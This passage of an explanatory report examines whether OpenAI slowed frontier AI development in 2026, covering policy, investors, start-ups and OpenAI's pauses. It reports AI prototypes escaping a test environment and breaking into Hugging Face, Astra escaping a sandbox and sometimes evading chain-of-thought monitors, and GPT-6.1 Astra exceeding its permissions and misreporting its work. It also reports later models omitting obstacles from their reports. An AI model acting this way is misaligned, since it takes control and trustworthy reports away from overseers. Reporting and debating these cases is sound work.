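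The formal policy was milder. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies could choose to let the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not publish it. It met AI companies the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already suggested changes to a draft. Such a review can delay a release but does little to slow training.

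Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained in a letter on 4 August that the administration's approach was unpredictable. They asked what standards it used to judge a model a security risk, which agencies decided and under what legal authority, and how a company could appeal. The letter was more about the government's earlier interventions than about anything Altman had said.

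Congress had also begun to act before the podcast. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" their systems down, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Throttling a system is at least related to pacing, but the ability to slow or stop a running model does not limit how quickly a company builds a better one.

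By 7 August Trump was complaining that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", in a Punchbowl News interview covered by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*. PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026) took this as a move towards deregulation, and noted that even Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, wanted a basic set of rules. Trump's complaint does not rule out support for controls that the White House could apply and lift as it chose, but it gave little encouragement to anybody hoping for a law and none to the idea of an international agreement on pace. Altman had asked for government to make the decision, but Trump was chiefly worried about losing the race.

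### What investors made of it

Investors had a lot of money staked on continued AI progress. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares.

After Altman's remarks in Washington, Micah Zimmerman argued on the investment site The Motley Fool that stricter vetting could strengthen Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, which already spend billions on security and infrastructure and can withstand delays. Under such vetting, he said, small AI companies might not be able to afford to release a frontier model. He also thought investors should rethink the more aggressive growth forecasts behind some AI shares, but he did not advise them to rush to sell.

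Together, the two lessons imply that Microsoft and Alphabet could gain a larger share of a market that grows more slowly, but Zimmerman did not estimate which effect would be bigger. His argument is weakest for Nvidia, because a chipmaker gains little from its customers' compliance departments and could lose sales if those customers trained fewer models. The argument also assumes that rules would apply to small developers, which depends on thresholds like Anthropic's. The Motley Fool disclosed that it held and recommended shares in all three companies.

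Zimmerman cited no movement in share prices, and there was no direct way to see one because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet listed. Meta's shares fell by as much as 10% in after-hours trading on 29 July, a day after the podcast and Zuckerberg's column, but Meta's results are a much more likely cause than Altman's conditional remark. Nolan noted that Meta had just reported a 55% rise in costs and a 14% fall in profit, and the company had also raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Altman's effect on other AI shares would be similarly hard to measure, because Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's parameters, the employees' letter and a round of company results all came within three days.

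## What did commentators say it meant for companies that build products on frontier models?

A company whose product runs on somebody else's model can't leave as quickly as investors can sell their shares when the outlook changes. It sends each customer's request to a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an interface called an API, and pays for every token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) that goes in or comes out.

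Much of the advice to these companies came from vendors, newsletter writers and venture investors, who had something to sell them or had invested in them. Some of it came before Altman's remark or was about something other than pacing.

### How a product company depends on its supplier

The supplier of a frontier model sets its price and decides who may use it. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was in talks to buy the company. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, a government order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* described the "kill-switch risk" as "painfully evident" after that. Madrona is a venture capital firm, so it has an interest in which suppliers start-ups choose.

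The supplier also decides when to retire an old model. SoftwareSeni, a software vendor, wrote that models once stayed in service for 12 to 18 months but that this was shrinking towards six months. Anthropic gave about 62 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. After a retirement, a product's requests either fail or go to an unplanned substitute, so the company has to retest its product on a new model.

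Many companies plan their products around a model that doesn't exist yet. The Decoder reported that Altman had encouraged this, advising that 95% of start-ups should assume OpenAI's models would keep improving quickly. A start-up built on fixing a weakness in today's model has nothing left to sell once the next model fixes it. Altman had warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" start-ups, but Olson, who ran one, replied in *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups* (2024) that he wasn't worried.

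Founders who took Altman's advice were counting on models to improve quickly. If OpenAI slowed down, their products could end up needing a model that nobody was selling.

### Later releases

Violetta Bonenkamp, a European entrepreneur who runs a start-up training business, gave the most direct warning. In *Sam Altman News*, Bonenkamp (2026) told founders to write down what would break if prices or access changed, or if "a safety-driven delay hits a release schedule". She also told them to list the features that depend on each model and decide which ones they could do without. She gave this advice because Altman had talked about the singularity and about slowing down within days of each other. That is a good reason to have a plan, but she did not estimate how likely a delay was or how long it might last.

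Altman gave founders nearly the opposite forecast at Startup School 2026, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, where he said the next six months might feel "equivalent to the last two years of model progress". The AI Corner, in a post sponsored by a company selling AI tools for websites, advised founders to expect a much better model by the end of the year than the one they were testing on, and to stop designing features around the limits of current models.

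A company that took both of Altman's forecasts seriously would have to prepare for faster and slower progress. The safest way to do that is to sell a product that already works on today's models, without relying on them to improve.

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 releases a month from the major laboratories, but large improvements in the best available model typically came three and a half months apart. At that rate, a three-month delay at the frontier would set a product company back by roughly one large improvement.

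Many customers would not notice at first. Tunguz cited data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about a quarter of the OpenAI tokens that customers used. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after its launch. Customers who need the best model for difficult work are the most exposed, and Tunguz gave software architecture and security design as the clearest examples.

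Some product companies might welcome a slower pace, because they would spend less time switching models if suppliers replaced them less often. Balderton, another venture capital firm, argued during an earlier lull that "AI slowing down is good for startups", because small teams could catch up through clever engineering. But that lull came from the rising cost of better models, and Balderton was writing about teams that compete on the models themselves.

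### Limits on sensitive capabilities

Commentators who expected tighter limits on what models will do could point to Hugging Face's trouble with American models during the July break-in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion partly with AI, then tried to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without any stolen credentials or attack data leaving its systems.

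GLM-5.2 did the forensic work, a less dramatic role than some accounts suggested. Forlini (2026), in the headline of *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the model was used "to battle" the attack. MindStudio's *Sam Altman on AI's Pace* went further and called Hugging Face "outmatched", partly because it lacked comparable defensive tools. Hugging Face's own report does not support that, since it describes an analysis fast enough to "match the adversary's speed". MindStudio sells an app builder with access to more than 200 models, so it benefits when customers worry about relying on a single model.

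People also drew different lessons from the case. David Sacks wrote on X that there was no reason to limit American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, told Forlini that they had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's report was more restrained than either man's comments. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

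This happened before Altman talked about pacing, under safeguards already in place. Slower development would not by itself block any customer's request. The case is relevant to pacing only if laboratories slow down by refusing more kinds of work or by limiting their strongest models to approved users. If they did, security companies would probably suffer first, because their legitimate work closely resembles an attack.

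OpenAI's Greg Brockman accepted part of this criticism in September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the industry's instinct to "restrict access massively" when models became good at hacking had delayed defenders. He wanted them to have strong models before attackers did. He also advised every company to treat its security as an incident already under way, as OpenAI had done by moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work. OpenAI sells the models he was recommending, but his advice would also make sense with other companies' models.

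### A second supplier or an open-weight fallback

Bonenkamp told founders to list backup providers, probably the most common advice of the summer. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) suggested sending the hardest and most regulated work to frontier models and the rest to efficient open ones. It estimated that this would cut the cost of running models on most of a company's work by 60% to 90%.

Many developers were already using cheaper models. Tunguz found that 84% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, went to models not close to the state of the art. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the traffic. They scored about 77% as well as the best model on a general index of ability, at a fortieth of Fable 5's price. As Tunguz acknowledged, OpenRouter's data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google,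 so the true share of frontier models is likely higher. IT Brief New Zealand reported that a Gartner analyst saw companies in Asia and the Pacific widely trying out open-weight models, some of them in finished products.

Cost was the main reason for most of this, which would have happened even if Altman had never mentioned pacing. However, Software Strategies Blog reported a Gartner forecast that multi-year contracts would cover 75% of customers' spending on foundation models (the general-purpose models that products run on) by 2030, up from 20% in 2025. Such contracts make it harder for customers to leave when a release is late. Companies that buy finished software may not get to choose a model at all. Tunguz gave the example of Salesforce building Claude into its products, so that customers who want a different model have to negotiate for it.

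### What a three-month delay might cost

A hypothetical firm that sells contract-checking software earns $500,000 a month and pays its only model supplier $300,000. It expects the next model to do the same work for 40% less, which would cut the bill to $180,000. Each month of delay would therefore cost the firm $120,000, or $360,000 over three months.

The firm's easy work accounts for $100,000 of its current bill, and a second supplier would do it for $20,000. Connecting and testing the second supplier has a one-time cost of $180,000, and keeping the product working with both suppliers costs $20,000 a month.

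| Monthly cost | Before the new model | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy work with the first supplier | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Easy work with the second supplier | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Keeping the product working with both | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net saving from the second supplier | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The firm would recover the cost of the second supplier in nine months if the new model arrives on time, or in three if the model is three months late and the supplier is ready when the delay begins. After those three months of delay, the firm would still be $360,000 behind its plan.

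A second supplier that the firm keeps only as a fallback is harder to justify. It would cost $420,000 in the first year and wouldn't help with a late release, because the old model would still work. It would help if the firm lost access altogether, which would cost $200,000 a month. On these figures, the fallback would be worth the money only if the firm expected to lose access for more than two months in a year, or feared that customers would leave for good.

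Claims about savings also need care. In the example, the second supplier is 80% cheaper for the easy work, but after upkeep it reduces the whole bill by only a fifth. Real price gaps can be much wider, as Tunguz's figures show, though a cheaper model that makes more mistakes also needs more checking. Price gaps can also narrow. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* described a price war in July, after Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released cheap, competitive models within eight days. If the first supplier has to cut its prices too, the firm saves less by using the second.

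### More value in the product around the model

Bonenkamp argued that "workflow design beats raw capability over time". She meant that customers will pay for a tool that does one job reliably, with clear permissions and a person to check the results, but will hesitate to buy one that is brilliant but legally messy. The AI Corner gave founders similar advice after the podcast. It reported Altman's view that intelligence might become a commodity, like crude oil, while computing power, a familiar brand and close ties to customers' daily work would be harder to copy.

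Pacing would strengthen this argument in one respect, because competitors that have to use the same generation of models for longer can stand out only through what they build around it. Their work would also keep its value for longer. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions for particular tasks to guide its models, and that some of these now made its new model, Astra, perform worse. A product company whose main asset is such instructions can lose much of that asset in one release, so it has good reason to hope for a slower pace.

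But customer records, permissions and links to other software remain useful after the model is upgraded. Founders unsure whether what they are building will remain useful could test their product on a stronger model without the added instructions and see whether it gets worse.

### Altman's message to founders

Altman wanted founders to see OpenAI as a platform. According to the Chinese transcript 龙 published, he told O'Shaughnessy that OpenAI's business was selling AI for others to build on, and that it had no interest in swallowing every start-up or building a product for every industry.

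Altman was also telling people that there had never been a better time to start a company. Jensen Huang and Y Combinator's Garry Tan said the same at Startup School, according to an attendee from the law firm Fredrikson, because AI weakens the advantage of established companies and a few people with AI agents can now do far more. Altman said a coding agent could now build in about seven minutes what had taken three months at his first start-up. He still held this view in September, when Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) quoted him on "the best time in the world to do a startup". Axios added that most people don't feel they have the time or the AI skills to start one.

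Founders could use the agents Altman described just as well during a slowdown. The promise that OpenAI will leave room for start-ups is more doubtful, because OpenAI may also compete with them. Brockman said in September that when OpenAI enters an industry it tries to work with the companies already there, but "we often do compete very hard". His example was health care, where about 300 million people a week bring questions to ChatGPT and OpenAI was building separate products for doctors and hospitals.

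Altman's account of OpenAI's difficult year gives founders another reason for caution. He told O'Shaughnessy that in early 2025 OpenAI feared its revenue would not grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, so it branched out into consumer apps and media, partly to use the chips. It narrowed its focus again when demand proved strong. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could move back into its customers' markets if pacing slowed its revenue, though this is conjecture.

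### An advantage for large companies

MindStudio shared Altman's worry that heavy rules after the break-in could lead to regulatory capture. This would hurt product companies indirectly, because fewer suppliers would compete for their business. Brookings, a Washington research institute, already regarded the market as concentrated and dismissed the Chinese and French open-source models as insignificant. Tunguz's figures appear to conflict with that dismissal, at least for the developers who use OpenRouter.

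Staggered releases could hurt small product companies more directly. When a laboratory first offers a model to a short list of approved partners, a large bank or software company is more likely to be on the list than a four-person start-up. In June, in the post that Willison quoted, Dean Ball had complained about serving frontier models only to "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". His concern was the laboratories' costs, but start-ups left off the list would also have to compete for weeks or months against rivals with a better model. Large companies can also more easily afford a second supplier, since connecting one costs no less for a small company.

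### What customers had experienced by December

In the first weeks after the podcast, founders who had planned for rapid progress were right. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) called the pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

At the end of September, news emerged that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, a delay much like the one Bonenkamp had told founders to prepare for. According to Gangwar, people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Companies that sell AI agents probably had the most to lose, because less supervision makes their products cheaper to run, but how much they did lose is conjecture. They missed an improvement but could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was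 only a few weeks old.

Anthropic's customers faced a worse disruption in June, when the government's order took away models they were already using. The order was unrelated to pacing, and a company that had prepared only for late releases would not have been ready for it. A tested alternative from another supplier would have helped, as it did when Hugging Face's first choice of models refused to read its logs.

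## Did OpenAI slow down after July 2026?

Customers saw little sign of a slowdown before the end of September, but OpenAI could have slowed its research without their noticing. It could also have talked about slowing down while changing nothing. Four questions help separate what it did from what it said: whether it delayed a release, whether it cut back training or the computing power used for it, whether it accepted a limit that someone else could enforce, and whether it lost money or fell behind competitors because of its caution.

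A company can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If it delays releases but trains at full speed, its strongest models keep improving out of public view. If it can lift a limit by itself, the limit lasts only as long as it wants. And if it gives up nothing by being cautious, it may only be doing what it would have done anyway. None of the tests gives an exact answer, because OpenAI had published no timetable in July that outsiders could use to measure a delay.

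Most of the record concerns Astra, the family of models that OpenAI was preparing when Altman gave his July interview.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Release delayed? | Training reduced? | Limit that others could enforce? | Cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Stopped some training for two weeks | Unclear | Yes, in part | No | Lost research time |
| 7 August | Held back work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Yes | Yes, in part | No, its own framework | Lost research time |
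| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | Not directly | Yes, until 28 August | No | Delay and extra monitoring |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | Monitoring of customers' use |
| 9–14 September | Asked for mandatory rules and promised access to outside evaluators | No | No | Not yet | Little so far |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, cancelled | Unknown | No | Probably lost sales |
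| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | No | No | Unknown |
| 30 November | Proposed that laboratories agree on limits to capability | No | No | Only if others agree | None yet |

### What OpenAI paused

Altman's "We paused training" referred to several interruptions, which OpenAI listed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Straight after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what could restart.

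OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks later, OpenAI specified in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause covered some but not all of Astra's training. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

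So the pause went well beyond the prototype that OpenAI had deactivated in July. Scott Alexander had considered a pause on one model or on all of them. The actual pause fell between the two, but it included models that OpenAI meant to sell.

Reports differed on how much work OpenAI had paused. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote in Time that the company had "paused frontier training efforts". Reuters, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development", a broader pause than OpenAI described. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, was more exact, writing that OpenAI had paused "some aspects" of training while other research and work on customer products continued.

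The two-week pause had already ended when OpenAI announced it. On 18 August, the largest run was still on hold, and it stayed on hold for ten more days. A good deal of smaller work had also not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so for a while the controls held back capabilities work more than safety work.

The new monitoring will probably outlast the pause. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. These read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the staff on call can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

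OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If each job needs 20% more computing power, a laboratory with a fixed number of machines can run about 17% fewer jobs. That slows research noticeably, but a laboratory could make up for it by buying 20% more machines.

The total cost of the episode is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that investigating the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), so even the higher estimate equals less than three hours of that spending. The pause itself must have cost far more than the investigation, mostly in lost research time. Two weeks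 of all OpenAI's computing would cost about $1.9 billion, but the pause certainly cost much less, since the company kept serving customers and running other research.

### Did the break-in reach the "Critical" level?

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. The next day it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of what the model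 could do in a cyberattack.

On 18 August, Forlini and The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* both reported that Astra had reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had written that day only that Astra "may meet" it. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September. By then, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several previously unknown flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

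OpenAI did not settle whether the models in the Hugging Face break-in had been at that level too. In August it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two, one level lower, at "High", but it gave no rating for the prototype. On 1 September it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had never given the prototype that rating, though the prototype could still have met the definition.

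One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The break-in closely resembles this. The models' goal was to do well in a test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Nolan reported that they used a previously unknown flaw together with stolen credentials. But critics had described OpenAI's test environment as poorly secured and the attack as noisy, so it is debatable whether the targets were well defended or the strategy was new. The other way to reach Critical requires success against many critical systems, which a single episode can hardly prove.

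Either answer is awkward for OpenAI. If the prototype was at the Critical level, the company had been developing it without the safeguards it had promised to have in place during development. If it was not, a model below the threshold had escaped and broken into several companies' systems, and OpenAI had set the threshold too high to prevent that. OpenAI said its retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the break-in. Those tests are reassuring about customers' use of the models, but they do not establish how capable the prototype was.

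OpenAI had promised to halt development, but with Astra it stopped only the parts of the work that fell short of the new rules, moved them to more secure systems and restarted them one at a time. The framework had some effect, since OpenAI held work back because of a rule it had written in 2023. But the company also decided when it had done enough, and it went from "cannot rule out" to a judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in less than four weeks.

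### "A good time to slow down"

Altman was blunter in August than in July, when he had hedged with "may". "I think it is a good time to slow down," he told Heath, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*. He was describing a decision OpenAI had already made.

His reason had also changed. On the podcast he had wanted to give society time to protect itself, but now he cited research results showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models were behaving in ways their developers had not intended. The Deep View reported that the models were also improving faster than OpenAI had expected. Hospitals and banks can do little about misalignment even with more time, so OpenAI had to solve it. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said. He said OpenAI had moved significant computing power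 and a significant number of researchers to alignment and monitoring.

OpenAI was behind when it paused, which on balance makes the pause more credible. In Heath's longer profile, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (26 August 2026), Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ThePrint's summary of the interview noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. A company that is behind has more to lose by stopping, especially when it is preparing to go public, though one could also suspect it of presenting its delays as a virtue.

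Altman defended iterative deployment on David Senra's podcast four days before the large training run restarted. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he argued that nobody could make AI safe by cutting themselves off from reality. He said that OpenAI had built something most people in 2015 would have considered close to AGI, and that pessimists should revise their forecasts because the world had not ended. But he conceded that safety would be harder from here on.

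This fits with pausing a training run, but it means Altman's call to slow down was not a proposal to return to the caution of the GPT-2 days. He also told Senra that most of his energy went into research and computing power.

### The release of Astra

On 2 September, the day before Astra came out, Altman said that OpenAI would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". In the same interview, given at a G20 meeting in North Carolina and published by Axios as *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". The two statements are compatible only if he expected safety research to move very fast.

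Greg Brockman gave much the same account. He told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

Astra is a good case for checking this because OpenAI published safety results with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest puzzles in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets nearby. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to break into those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

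But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra could control what it wrote there better than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Critics thought this should have stopped the release. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the company could no longer be trusted and quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who accused it of "burning down the only meaningful bit of safety assurance we actually have". OpenAI had already said in its safety overview that the evasions came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

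The disagreement is about what progress a laboratory must make before going ahead. Astra qualified if the model only had to behave better in tests, but not if OpenAI also had to be at least as able as before to detect bad behaviour that the tests miss. The second standard seems safer, because a model that can hide its reasoning also makes good test results less reliable. OpenAI spent extra computing power on monitoring customers' use of Astra and at first gave its strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, but it did not wait until it could follow the model's reasoning as well as it had followed the previous model's.

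### September's promises

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist went further than Altman. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to.

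But Pachocki also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think the field should collectively choose to greatly accelerate this research, but he expected that to happen on the current path and wanted to steer it or coordinate a slowdown, preferably both. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that defenders would need them against other people's AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described his warning as odd coming "from the man who runs research at the company shipping fastest".

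On 9 September OpenAI asked for limits it could not lift by itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". He endorsed four California bills, including one to create a system of independent safety assessors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. He wanted the national rules to cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems and to exempt start-ups and most open models. This exemption weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep small competitors out.

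The same day, New York legislator Alex Bores questioned whether OpenAI's lobbying matched its words. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Lehane had listed the independent audits in the Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI supported. Both could be right if OpenAI had fought an earlier version or backed a weaker one, and Lehane's admission about California shows that the company's positions were changing. The text of the amendments its lobbyists requested would be better evidence than either statement.

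Altman then told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs, though some of them might not agree. The offer still depended on competitors at that point. Bloomberg reported the meeting on 11 September, and Slashdot carried a summary.

Altman's position became less conditional over the weekend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down and promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down*).

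OpenAI's promise to give evaluators desks could matter a good deal for pacing if the company lets them see training as well as finished models. Evaluators couldn't stop a training run, but they could check whether a company that says it has paused one really has. In August the public had only OpenAI's word for what it had stopped, and laboratories have little reason to copy restraint they can't verify.

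Amodei had also asked the US government for an exemption from competition law so that labs could discuss safety together. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* that Altman also distinguished pacing from stopping. Altman thought policies like the Preparedness Framework had focused too much on releasing finished models and too little on developing them. OpenAI now wrote "explicit safety cases" before any training run it expected to make its models much more capable.

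A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to start. Engineers use them for projects such as nuclear plants and railways, where a regulator usually reads the argument and can reject it. If only OpenAI reads its own cases, they are a useful discipline but not an outside limit. They do move the decision to the right point, before an activity starts, since the July break-in happened before any release.

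Altman accepted that the change would have drawbacks but thought it was worth making to keep people confident in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The next day, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that the company must set its pace based on safety, not business pressure.

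### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

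This is the clearest case of a delayed release in the record. Kirsten Korosec had doubted in July that OpenAI could bring in revenue and pace itself at the same time. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue when it gave up a product it had been about to sell, and no outside body had ordered it to do so.

There are reasons not to make too much of it. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and business customers would have found out, so safety and commercial interests favored the same decision. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A harder case would be a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only a test they did not care about, such as a test of whether its reasoning was readable. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which came close to being such a case.

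The replacement came in mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A similar but more serious fault had contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. OpenAI dealt with the new models' omissions partly by adding instructions in Codex, which reduced them substantially.

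So the cancellation delayed OpenAI by roughly a month and a half. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay to Astra in August and the cancellation in September support this, though OpenAI was still releasing models more often than most companies ever have.

### The proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

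On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

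The measure they suggested for the limit, perplexity, came from Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a better model gives more probability to the one that actually follows. If a model typically gives the right token a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A stronger model might have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and has fallen fairly steadily as laboratories have trained larger models on more text.

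Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

His last objection is serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more powerful. Reinforcement learning was also the training that OpenAI had paused in August because it was worried about its models, and a perplexity limit alone would not have restricted those runs.

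Although neither company was yet bound by anything, the exchange went further than Altman's "may have to" in July. One laboratory had offered a measurable limit, and its main competitor had replied with data.

### What did not slow down

OpenAI kept expanding its supply of computing power. Altman told Senra that the build-out was possibly the most expensive infrastructure project in history, according to Huxiu. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips at once, its first run on that scale, and was also designing its own chip. Altman and the host John Collison were still discussing gigawatt data centres at the end of October, in the Cheeky Pint (2026) podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

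More chips alone do not prove that OpenAI was training faster, but they make it easier to speed up again. A lab that stops for two weeks while its stock of chips keeps growing can make up some of the lost time afterwards.

OpenAI also kept releasing models frequently. Gangwar counted three GPT-6 models in September, and the two models released in November brought the total to five in under three months. By 9 September, Axios reported, OpenAI had also revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI therefore had a better model within days of releasing Astra, its best public model, despite the pause.

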